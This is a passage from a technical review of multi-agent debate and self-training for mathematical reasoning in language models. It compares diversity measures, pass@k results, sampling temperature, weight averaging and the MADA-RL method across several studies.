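| Open-RS3 | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.0, +1.4 | −0.9, +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0, +0.2 | +4.4, +2.2 | +6.1, −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5, −3.6 | +0.8, +1.2 | +6.3, +0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7, +13.5 | +11.9, +10.4 | +5.8, +9.7 |

DeepScaleR on the AMC and II-Thought on AIME 2024 both gained at k = 1 but lost at k = 5 and k = 10, which doesn't quite fit Hochlehnert and colleagues' statement that pass@k fell only alongside pass@1. However, the AIME sets have 30 questions each and the AMC set has 40, so each of these losses amounts to roughly one question. The large gains of S1.1-7B suggest that finetuning on a stronger model's answers can widen the range of problems a model solves, but a self-training loop has no stronger model to learn from.

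The choice of k may explain much of the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with known answers, using several kinds of reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a common one, scores on AIME 2025 rose by 3.4 points at k = 1 and 1.7 at k = 8, but fell by 0.1 at k = 16 and 6.6 at k = 256, so a test that stopped at k = 10 would have missed the decline.

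Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. Their training drew eight answers per problem. If one in eight answers is right, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's most common solutions more probable and the others less so. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its level before training.

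This evidence comes from one training set and models of one size. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the solution. Still, the explanation fits Qin and colleagues' finding that correct answers to the easiest questions lost 43.8% of their diversity during self-training, compared with 19.7% for the hardest.

Filtering by the majority answer also favours easy questions, because those that all three generators get right supply the most training examples. Each generator's answers should therefore become less varied fastest on the questions where it has least room to improve.

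It is less clear how much this hurts a group of three agents, which produces only three first answers per question. A loss that is obvious across hundreds of samples may have little effect on three. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@4 by 0.8 points and lowered pass@8 by 1.6.

### Four measures of diversity between agents

Subramaniam and colleagues compared the full method with single-agent finetuning on MATH, using four measures of how much the agents differ. All four use answers from the end of the debate, which the critics write. None compares the generators' first answers with one another, although the claim that separate training preserves diverse reasoning is mainly about the generators.

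The two systems also didn't answer under the same conditions. For example, the experimenters measured agreement under single-agent finetuning by prompting one model three times and taking a vote, while the critics in the full method had read summaries of other answers. Debate usually brings final answers closer together, so this difference probably makes the full method look less diverse when measured by agreement. It could make the method look more diverse when measured by the wording of responses, since critics that read different summaries have different material to write about.

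#### Likelihood of other critics' answers

The first measure takes answers from some critics and asks how improbable another critic finds them. For an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …],

where x is the prompt and P is the probability that the scoring critic assigns. A higher value means a less expected answer. The value rose over the training iterations for the full method and was higher than for single-agent finetuning.

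A rise can have two causes, because the average NLL is the sum of two quantities:

average NLL = variety of the writer's own answers (entropy) + difference between writer and scorer (KL divergence).

Suppose two critics each choose between two methods with equal probability. Counting only the choice of method, the average NLL is ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the critics are identical. The average is also 0.69 if the critic writing the response always uses the second method and the critic scoring it gives that method a probability of 50%, but in this case the critics differ. Copies of a single finetuned model are identical, so their average NLL reflects only the randomness in that model's own answers.

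Subtracting each critic's negative log-likelihood on its own answers would isolate the difference between critics. The score also needs an adjustment for length because every extra token adds to the total, but the description doesn't include one.

#### Dissimilarity of embeddings

The second measure uses only answers that match the majority answer, which removes differences in the final result. For two such answers with embeddings e₁ and e₂, the dissimilarity is

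1 − cos(e₁, e₂).

This measure is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It stayed about level for the full method and dropped considerably for single-agent finetuning.

Leaving out disagreeing answers is sensible, since otherwise the score could rise just because more agents make mistakes. The remaining differences could be in method, but also in wording, length or layout. Dang and colleagues' operation counts would better separate differences in method from the others on GSM8K, though MATH solutions are harder to reduce to a list of operations.

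The description of the embedding is also puzzling. Subramaniam and colleagues say they fed each answer to the encoder of T5-3B, a Google language model, and took the vector for its classification token. Some encoders, such as BERT, put such a token at the start of every text, but T5 normally has none. The researchers may have used the vector of the first ordinary token or added a token that T5 was never trained to use. Neither is a standard way to summarize a whole text. The drop for single-agent finetuning shows that the score responds to something, but it's hard to say what. An embedding model built to compare texts would be a better choice.

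#### Disagreement with the majority

The third measure is the easiest to interpret. For N agents, it is

1 − (number of agents whose final answer is the majority answer) / N.

With three agents, the diversity measure is 0 when they all agree, 1/3 when one disagrees and 2/3 when all three differ. Its average over 500 questions held steady for the full method and dropped for single-agent finetuning.

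Disagreement can simply be error, so a fall in this measure is not bad in itself. If all the agents answered every question correctly, the measure would be 0, so a system that keeps improving must eventually score lower. For single-agent finetuning, the fall probably was bad, because accuracy also declined after the first iteration. The model's answers agreed more often without being correct more often, which is the best sign in these measurements that narrowing did harm.

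#### Divergence scored by an outside model

The fourth measure is KL divergence, the same quantity that appeared inside the average NLL. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence between two agents' distributions over methods is 0 when the distributions are identical. It is about 1.76 nats if one agent uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse.

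Subramaniam and colleagues had Gemma-2 2B assign likelihoods to the text of the answers, and used these instead of the agents' own probabilities to estimate each agent's distribution. They then averaged the divergence between distributions over all pairs of agents. The full method produced consistently higher divergence than single-agent finetuning.

The result depends on how Gemma models the two texts. Two answers sampled from the same model also differ in text, so the measured divergence can be above zero when the true divergence is zero. For the open models, the experimenters could have given each copy the same prompt and compared the copies' next-token probabilities, which would show directly whether training had made their output distributions differ.

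A related test with LLaMA-3 measured how far each agent's answers had moved from the base model's. Critics' answers generally moved further than generators', and both moved further in later iterations. The larger shift for critics doesn't show that their weights changed more, because revising is a different task from answering and LLaMA-3's critics trained at a lower learning rate than its generators in the first iteration. The test also doesn't show whether the copies differ from one another, since three copies could all move the same way.

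### Equal scores, unequal usefulness

A diversity score alone is a weak measure of usefulness, because answers can differ by being wrong in different ways. For example, a problem might ask how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. The right answer is 155. A solver who subtracts 940 from 1215 as if they were ordinary numbers gets 275, and one who counts an hour too many gets 215.

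| Three agents' answers | Disagreement with the majority | Result of a vote | Right answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155, 155, 275 | 1/3 | Right | Yes |
| 275, 275, 155 | 1/3 | Wrong | Yes |
| 275, 275, 215 | 1/3 | Wrong | No |

The disagreement score is the same in every row. In the first row, the answer that differs from the other two is a mistake. In the second, it is the most valuable of the three, provided a critic recognises it. In the third, there is no correct answer to recover, and training on the majority answer would reinforce an error.

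Embedding dissimilarity has a similar weakness. Two agents could both reach 155 by counting up from 9:40, one in a short sentence and the other in a numbered list. Another two could use different methods, one adding 20, 120 and 15 minutes and the other converting both times to minutes after midnight and subtracting 580 from 735. The second pair is more useful because a mistake in one method would probably not appear in the other, but the first pair could score as high or higher if the encoder is sensitive to layout.

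Very bad text can also get a high diversity score. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained small models repeatedly on their own text and counted the share of distinct four-word sequences. For one model, Granite-3.3-2B, the share stayed near 100% and every sample still differed from the others, even as the output turned into incoherent strings of words and then into brackets and punctuation. The accuracy of the full debate method kept rising, so its text cannot have degraded this far, but a diversity score still needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

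### The link between diversity and accuracy

Subramaniam and colleagues report that embedding dissimilarity and accuracy on MATH rose together over training iterations for Phi-3 and Mistral. They take this as a sign that more diverse answers help a model keep improving.

This is weak evidence. Each model has only about five points, one per iteration, so a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test. That test also assumes the points are independent, but each iteration starts from the previous one's weights. Any two quantities that rise during training will appear linked, whether or not one affects the other. The paper also describes embedding dissimilarity as roughly constant under the full method, so the correlation depends on small changes in an imprecise measure.

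A better test is to change diversity deliberately and see whether accuracy changes too. Qin and colleagues did this with a single model. Their method, DIVE, keeps the answers from all earlier iterations, discards those whose embeddings are extreme outliers, and then picks training examples one at a time so that each adds as much diversity as possible. The table compares DIVE's best iteration with the ordinary loop's best iteration when both sample 50 answers per question in each iteration.

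| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding dissimilarity, correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy of one answer | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Embedding dissimilarity rose by 43% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH, but accuracy hardly changed, and pass@50 was slightly lower. The GSM8K answers also contained more distinct chains of equations, so the added variety wasn't only in wording. In the ordinary loop, accuracy on GSM8K improved by 10 to 12 points while diversity fell. Neither result fits a simple rule that more diversity brings more accuracy.

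But Qin and colleagues didn't use debates or votes. Good critics might have made use of the extra variety, as in the earlier calculations, where diverse generators improved the final score only when the critics were strong. The experiment does show that raising a diversity score isn't enough by itself.

### Self-training loops with several members

If separate copies preserve variety, loops with several members should lose it more slowly than loops with one. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, four models with separate shares of the data did better over ten iterations than a single model. A 2026 experiment by Liu and Han suggests that the way a program draws its random numbers can matter more than the number of members.

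They had models with 1 to 4 billion parameters continue passages from Wikipedia, then finetuned a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of the continuations. They repeated this for several generations. Each request used a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. When every request in every generation used the same seed, the draws favoured the same words at the same positions in many unrelated texts. Finetuning made those words more probable, and the next generation's identical draws favoured them again.

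With this repeated seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in seven single-model loops fell to between 4.5% and 38% by the third generation, but it stayed at 98% or more when each request had a different seed. A sampling fault may therefore have caused part of what looked like model collapse in some loops.

The same thing happened when three different models wrote into a shared pool and all trained on it. Each model kept at least 99.9% of its four-word sequences distinct with separate seeds, but two collapsed with the repeated seed and made the pool collapse too. Using several models didn't prevent collapse, and single-model loops with separate seeds kept nearly as much lexical variety as the group did.

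The comparison with debate is loose, because these models trained on each other's text, wrote free continuations instead of solving problems, and had no vote to filter their output. Lexical variety also doesn't reflect slower changes. In a second group of three models, the average embedding of the pool drifted just as far with separate seeds as with the repeated seed.

The finding about seeds matters for replicating the work of Subramaniam and colleagues. At the start, their generators' first answers differ only because of random sampling, so three generators with the same seed would write the same answer and build the same dataset. This evidently didn't happen in the original experiments, where a vote among untrained copies usually beat a single answer. But a replication should use a different seed for each copy and each question, including in single-agent finetuning.

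### Keeping one model's answers varied

A single model can also keep some variety in its answers through methods that use much less compute than training six separate copies. These methods matter here because the single-agent finetuning baseline in the diversity measurements used none of them.

One remedy is to average weights. Dang and colleagues took a version of the model from early in finetuning and one from the end, and set each weight to the average of the two:

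w = ½ × w(early) + ½ × w(late).

The early version gave more varied answers, and the late one was more accurate. The averaged model had both advantages, with higher pass@1 and pass@k than ordinary finetuning. With many samples per question on MATH-500, it was 5% to 7% better than the late version, whether a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose the final answer. Raising the temperature also increased variety but lowered accuracy. Averaging requires no extra computation when the model runs, because the result is still one model.

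Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, applied a similar idea to repeated self-training, mixing the finetuned weights with those of the original base model after each iteration. In their experiments, self-trained models improved on questions like those in the training set but got worse at other kinds of reasoning, while merged models improved on both. They attribute the decline to memorisation and argue that loss of variety isn't the main problem. Memorisation could also explain why single-agent finetuning declined after one iteration on a fixed set of 500 questions.

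Other remedies change the training objective or the choice of training problems. Klypa and Cherednichenko changed the objective to give more weight to rare patterns in the data and discourage overconfidence. They report more diverse output of similar quality. Chen and colleagues skipped problems that the model already solved fairly often. On MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science problems, this kept pass@256 at 81.1%, about the same as before training, while pass@1 rose from 24.4% to 37.1%. GRPO and two other reinforcement-learning methods didn't maintain pass@256 on that benchmark. Just stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 recovered part of the loss.

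These methods mostly preserve variety within one model, whereas separate training is meant to preserve it between models. If one model plays every agent in a debate, variety within that model could also keep the agents' answers different. A fairer test of separate training would therefore compare it with a single finetuned model that plays all the agents for five iterations and is averaged with its base model after each one.

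## Separately trained models compared with one model at high temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make one model's answers vary. It requires no extra weights or changes to training, so there would be little reason to train separate copies if it worked as well. Subramaniam and colleagues tested only very high temperatures and concluded that raising the temperature doesn't add the kind of diversity that improves accuracy. Later experiments support this at very high temperatures, but results at moderate settings are more mixed.

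### What temperature does to the probabilities

If a model gives token x the probability P(x), sampling at temperature t changes that probability to

P(x)^(1/t) / (sum over all tokens y of P(y)^(1/t)).

At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At temperature 2 the exponent is ½, so the formula takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the square roots. Suppose the next token has three candidates, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Their square roots are 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141, which add up to 1.373, so the new probabilities are about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

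Over twenty steps like this one, the chance of always taking the top token falls from about 12% (0.90²⁰) to about 0.06% (0.69²⁰). The extra variation is useful when the top token is one of several good ways to continue, but harmful when it is the only correct digit.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. In the example, a higher temperature makes the solution method that begins with the second-ranked token more common, but never more common than the method that begins with the first. Finetuning can reverse the ranking. If one generator learns to prefer the second token while another still prefers the first, the pair will use both methods often, and each generator can still be confident in every other step.

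Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of individual tokens, but it can change which final answer is most likely. Suppose a first token with probability 0.40 leads to a wrong answer, while two others, with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, both lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, but sampling at temperature 1 gives the right one 60% of the time.

A real vocabulary also has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose the only sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1% equally.

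| Temperature | Chance of picking a senseless token |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2.0 | 76% |

Programs often limit this damage by truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling. The min-p rule drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it would remove all 1,000 senseless tokens even at temperature 2. Top-p, another common rule, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. If the program applies top-p after the temperature, it would still keep more than 900 of the senseless tokens.

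### The test at temperature 2

Subramaniam and colleagues compared their separately trained system with single-agent finetuning in which every agent sampled at temperature 2. The separately trained system was more accurate over several training iterations. They published this result as a graph, without exact scores, and suggest that the more variable samples were less accurate.

A temperature of 2 is extreme, and they report no results for moderate values such as 1.2 or 1.5. They also don't mention truncation. Huang and colleagues had already found that the best temperature for voting rose to 1.2 after self-training, so a value near that would have been a stronger baseline.

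It is also unclear whether the agents ran at temperature 2 only in the test or also when generating their training data. If they did both, the majority answers used as labels would have been less reliable too. The full system also had trained critics, so its lead over this baseline doesn't isolate the effect of separate generators.

### Moderate temperatures

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested a range of temperatures on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with 16 answers per question and top-p truncation at 95%. The experiment didn't involve debate or repeated self-training.

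The paper mainly studies another way to vary answers, which is to add random vectors to the prompt. A language model first turns each token in a prompt into a vector called an embedding. For each answer, the experimenters added 20 new random vectors that were similar in size to real embeddings but matched no word. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Sampling | MATH-500, k = 4 | MATH-500, k = 16 | AIME 2024, k = 4 | AIME 2024, k = 16 |
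|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 15.2 | 23.3 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 82.3 | 90.4 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| Temperature 1.8 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Temperature 2.0 | 45.9 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Temperature 1.0 with random vectors | 85.6 | 92.8 | 21.4 | 36.7 |

With 16 answers, temperature made little difference between 1.0 and 1.5, and the gain on AIME was one question out of 30. With four answers, which is closer to the three that a group of generators writes, 1.0 was the best of the five temperatures on both benchmarks. The accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 fell from 73.9% at 1.0 to 20.8% at 2.0. If the models of Subramaniam and colleagues reacted at all similarly, their high-temperature baseline was unlikely to do well.

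Gradually lowering the temperature didn't help either. When it fell steadily from 2.0 to 1.0 over the length of an average answer, pass@16 on MATH-500 was 73.6%. This was worse than with a constant temperature of 1.8, even though the falling temperature was above 1.8 for only about the first 110 tokens. Apparently, sampling at a lower temperature later in an answer can't repair the damage from early mistakes.

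#### Why random vectors behave differently

The random vectors also mostly affect the opening, but they change the ranking of tokens. The rank correlation between first-token probabilities with and without the vectors was 0.71, whereas changing the temperature always leaves it at exactly 1. Single-answer accuracy stayed at 73.3%.

Their influence fades as the answer grows. The share of the model's attention that goes to L random vectors among n ordinary tokens is

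L / (L + n × e^g),

where g measures how much more strongly the model attends to an ordinary token than to a random one. With L = 20 and g = 0, the share is 17% when there are 100 ordinary tokens and 3% when there are 600.

One AIME question shows how a different opening can matter. It describes a list of positive integers that add up to 30, where 9 is the single most common value and the median is a whole number that isn't in the list. The list must have an even length, because the median of an odd-length list is always one of its entries. Of 16 ordinary answers, three considered an even length and none was correct. With random vectors, six considered it and three were correct, though two of those three contained faulty reasoning.

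There is some evidence of an advantage, but it is weak. On MATH-500 at k = 16, random vectors and sampling at temperature 1.0 differ by five questions out of 500. On AIME, random vectors solved all six questions that ordinary sampling solved, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, five questions that only one method solved would all go to the same method about one time in 16.

### Why the same temperature everywhere does harm

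Most steps in a mathematical solution offer no useful choice. Suppose a solution starts with a choice between two good methods, which the model picks 90% and 10% of the time. Nineteen calculation steps follow, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token a probability of 0.01.

| How the answer is sampled | Uses the rarer method | Makes no slip | Correct answer by the rarer method |
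|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 throughout | 10% | 83% | 8% |
| Temperature 2 throughout | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| Temperature 2 for the method, greedy afterwards | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Temperature 1, from a copy that prefers the rarer method 90% of the time | 90% | 83% | 74% |

Temperature 2 makes the model try the rarer method more often but halves the number of correct solutions that use that method. The last row is the best case for separate training, in which a copy has specialised without getting worse at calculation. The original experiments didn't show that this happens. In the third row, one model achieves part of the same effect, provided that a program can identify which steps allow a choice.

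Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, built such a program. They define the sampling risk at a position as

accuracy with greedy decoding from here − average accuracy after sampling the next token and then decoding greedily.

If greedy decoding gives the right answer and 30% of the sampled tokens lead to a wrong one, the risk is 0.3. Troshin and colleagues first looked at 100 correct solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at places where the model was about to write a whole number. In one shopping problem, the greedy token gave the price of a pair of cleats as 20 and led to the correct total of 115. Sampling 30 instead began the calculation "30 − 20 = 10" and led to a wrong total of 105.

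They then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state. Their method, selective sampling, uses greedy decoding where the predicted risk is high and min-p sampling elsewhere. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against diversity, which they traced by varying the temperature.

| Questions | Selective sampling | min-p | top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
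| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| MATH prealgebra | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The choice of truncation rule alone makes a clear difference, which is another reason to include one in the temperature-2 baseline. Selective sampling adds a further gain of about the same size. The difference between it and min-p is small at temperatures of 0.5 or less and larger at high temperatures. Unlike the debate method, selective sampling needs known answers to train its classifier, although about 500 questions were enough.

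Troshin and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct word sequences in correct answers, so part of the gain may come from varied wording, which wouldn't help a critic much. They also didn't test whether the more varied answers improved a vote.

### Accuracy against coverage

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why high temperatures fail. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model covers. At most positions only a few tokens are acceptable, so raising the temperature moves probability mainly onto bad ones. They estimate that 90% of the next-token probability falls on 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and on 3.9% for stories.

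For a single token, their theorem says that

precision ≤ (share of the vocabulary that is acceptable) × e^(Z/t),

where Z is the largest gap between the scores that the model gives to any two tokens before turning them into probabilities. Suppose 1% of tokens are acceptable and Z is 10. At temperature 5, precision can't exceed 7.4%. At temperature 2 the limit comes out at 148%, so it rules out nothing. The theorem explains the eventual collapse but says little about settings between 1 and 2.

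The experiments varied the temperature of Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on 165 competitive programming problems. They measured precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. As the temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all, then fell.

This version of recall can be misleading, because it also rises when single answers get worse. Olmo-1B, a small open model finetuned to write Python for mathematics questions, had a precision of 42.0% and a recall of 36.6% at temperature 1, so its pass@100 was 78.6%. At temperature 1.6, recall rose to about 47%, but precision fell to about 20% and pass@100 to about 67%.

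Verine and colleagues propose training the model to cover more possibilities from the start. One of their objectives multiplies the usual training signal for each token by P(x)^(1−α), where P(x) is the model's current probability for that token. With α = 1.4, a token given a 2% chance counts about 4.6 times as much as one given a 90% chance. The model therefore learns more from continuations to which it would otherwise assign little probability.

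The new objective raised Olmo-1B's recall to 46.1% but lowered its precision to 30.1%, so pass@100 was 76.2%, slightly below ordinary training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 0.5, the same figure rose from 47.8% to 51.6%. Training for coverage can help, but these results don't show that it reliably helps models solve more problems.

### When a higher temperature helps

Some evidence favors raising one model's temperature. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, pass@k generally improved as the temperature rose.

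This is more compatible with the results on MATH-500 than it seems. At temperature 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so a hundred tries are little more useful than one. Any increase from zero should therefore help, whereas *From Noise to Diversity* started at 1.0. HumanEval also has unit tests that identify a working program, so bad samples do no harm as long as at least one is good.

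The number of samples matters too. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question, and the model's chance of answering each correctly depends on the temperature as follows.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@3 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 52% |
| Higher temperature | 50% | 5% | 28% | 51% | 96% |

The low temperature is much better with one answer per question, and the higher temperature is much better with fifty. With three answers, the usual number in debate, the two perform almost equally. A temperature that does best in a study with a hundred samples per question can therefore do little for a group of three generators.

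In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured such curves for four models on programming, mathematics and a multiple-choice test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

Almost every question had a single best temperature. For some questions it was zero, where the model always succeeded, and the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, the model failed at zero, and its success rate rose to a peak and then declined. The peaks were at different temperatures, so one might expect a mixture of temperatures to beat any single one.

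Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture for each number of samples. It beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but choosing one temperature to suit the number of samples recovered much of that advantage. They conclude that the right temperature depends more on how many samples one can draw than on how hard each question is.

They compare one temperature with several, using the same model throughout. The results show that a single arbitrary setting is a poor test of what temperature can do, because the best value changes with the task and the number of answers. They didn't test whether a tuned temperature can match separately trained copies.

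### Other ways to get variety from one model

If temperature varies the wrong steps, another option is to vary the approach before the model starts writing. Wang and colleagues asked language models for ideas about each question and added a different one to the prompt for each attempt. The next table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-4o-mini solved at least once in 100 attempts at a temperature of 0.6.

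| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas | 78.5 | 73.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 92.1 |
| Four different models | 87.0 | 79.0 | 95.1 |

The model gained about half as much from its own ideas as from the ideas of four models. It gained less from the ideas of one other, weaker model than from its own. Using different models can therefore increase the gain, but different weights aren't enough if the other model has worse ideas.

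These gains depend on recognising the one correct attempt. When Wang and colleagues instead took a majority vote on MATH, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement. The debate method also relies on votes, for both its labels and its final answers, so it has the same limit.

#### Variety in the training data

Self-training needs varied solutions during data collection, even if the finished model gives only one answer per problem. *From Noise to Diversity* tested random vectors for this purpose on 32,737 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at most once in four ordinary tries. With eight new tries each, the model solved 23.8% of the problems using ordinary sampling and 49.7% using random vectors. Finetuning on the correct solutions raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.3% to 42.1% with ordinary sampling and to 43.8% with random vectors.

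The difference in solved problems probably overstates the benefit. The experimenters had chosen the problems because ordinary sampling failed on them, which favours any method that samples differently. The random vectors also produced a larger training set, so variety isn't the only possible reason the finetuned model was better.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, asked the model for different approaches. To find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, for example, a program could check every pair, sort the list first, or keep a table of the numbers it has already read. In one version, the model lists several approaches with a probability for each. In the other, it draws up a tree of decisions and follows different paths through it. In both versions, the model then writes a full solution for each approach, as if it had thought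 of the approach unprompted.

They finetuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the results and tested it with ordinary prompts. The following scores are averages over two sets of programming problems, counting only problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 tries.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 tries per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
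| Temperature 1.5, 4 tries | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Temperature 1.5, 64 tries | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Decision tree, 4 tries | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| List of approaches, 4 tries | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| List of approaches, 4 tries, incorrect solutions only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

High temperature added some useful variety here. Training on solutions from temperature 1.5 raised pass@64 by 2.8 points, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tries didn't raise it. Listing approaches raised it by 12.3 points, and giving the temperature method 16 times as many tries didn't narrow the difference.

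Higher temperature looked even better in a second task, planning the next part of a story. Gurung and colleagues counted a plan as useful if it made the real continuation at least 5% more predictable by their measure. They sampled 16 plans for each of 6,295 sections. Ordinary sampling produced at least one useful plan for 1,921 sections, the method of listing approaches did so for 2,835, and ordinary sampling at temperature 1.5 did so for 5,326. Story plans have many acceptable versions and few steps where one wrong token ruins the result, so they should tolerate higher temperatures than calculations do.

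The last row of the table is surprising, because a model trained only on failed programs did much better than one trained on correct but ordinary ones. Variety of approach may matter more than correctness on problems this hard. But unlike the ordinary programs, the failed ones also each begin from a definite plan. The model may have learned to commit to a plan early, which could help even if the plans weren't varied.

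By contrast, when Qin and colleagues selected for varied embeddings, accuracy hardly changed. Gurung and colleagues varied the approach itself and tested on much harder problems, and either difference could explain their larger gain. They also used one model throughout, with one extra request per problem to produce the approaches.

### How far the claim about temperature holds

Subramaniam and colleagues are very probably right that, for mathematics at temperature 2, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of more varied answers. But this is too strong as a general claim. Raising the temperature from very low to about 1 helps whenever a system can use several answers, and a temperature of 1.5 produced better training data for hard programming problems. Above 1, however, the gains in mathematics were small or absent, and other ways of varying one model's answers worked better.

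Beating a model at temperature 2 is therefore weak evidence that diversity requires separate weights. None of these studies compared separately trained generators with a single model whose temperature and truncation had been tuned for producing three answers. An even stronger baseline would be one finetuned model that lists three approaches and writes a first answer from each, with the same trained critics revising the results. If separate generators still performed better over five training iterations, this would show they add something one model can't easily reproduce.

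## Later experiments with separate and shared models

Subramaniam and colleagues gave each of their six agents, three generators and three critics, its own weights. A system could instead use only two sets of weights, with one generator model writing all three first answers and one critic model writing all three revisions. Later experiments mostly test whether different roles need different weights, and there is much less evidence about whether copies of the same role do.

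### Six adapters and a critic that has to beat the generators

MADA-RL, which Pulici and colleagues published in July 2026, is the closest descendant of the original method. It uses three generator adapters and three critic adapters for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned from the output of a much larger one. The agents train with GRPO on problems with known answers, and no two agents in the same role train on the same problems.

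In this kind of training, each sampled answer gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. A critic's advantage is the score described earlier, which compares it with the generators it reads, plus an adjustment for length:

advantage = 2 × (c − g) + L,

where c is the critic's correctness (1 or 0) and g is the generators' average. The length term L lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for right answers, with shorter ones scoring higher, and between −0.5 and 0 for wrong ones.

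On the easy pencil question from earlier, if all three generators correctly answer 12, then, leaving out the length term, a critic that also answers 12 gets 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, and a critic that answers 15 gets −2. On the harder question about the discounted shirt, if all three generators answer $96, a critic that finds the correct $100 gets 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, and one that repeats $96 gets 0.

On the shirt question, training acts only on right answers, making them more likely. On the pencil question, it acts only on wrong answers, making them less likely, which raises the probability of right ones. Over many samples, both kinds of update have the same average effect on a critic's chance of being right, even though the formula seems to put the most weight on questions the generators get wrong. In this kind of training, subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a question changes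 how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction.

Ordinary GRPO also subtracts a number for each question, the critic's own average score, and then divides by the spread of the scores. The two versions therefore differ mainly in noise and in how much weight each question gets. This may be why critics trained with ordinary GRPO scored 41.1%, close to the full method's 41.9%. The difference could be chance (p = 0.095).

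#### Where the two-point gain comes from

MADA-RL scores 41.9%, compared with 39.9% when the untrained base model plays all six agents in the same kind of debate, so the gain comes from training. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.0 to 3.0 points.

Pulici and colleagues also put STILL-3 and DeepScaleR into the same debates. Both are versions of the same base model that other groups trained to solve problems alone. The table includes versions of both that Pulici and colleagues retrained with a single LoRA adapter.

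| Who plays the six agents | First answers | After revision | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 36.1 | 39.9 | 3.8 |
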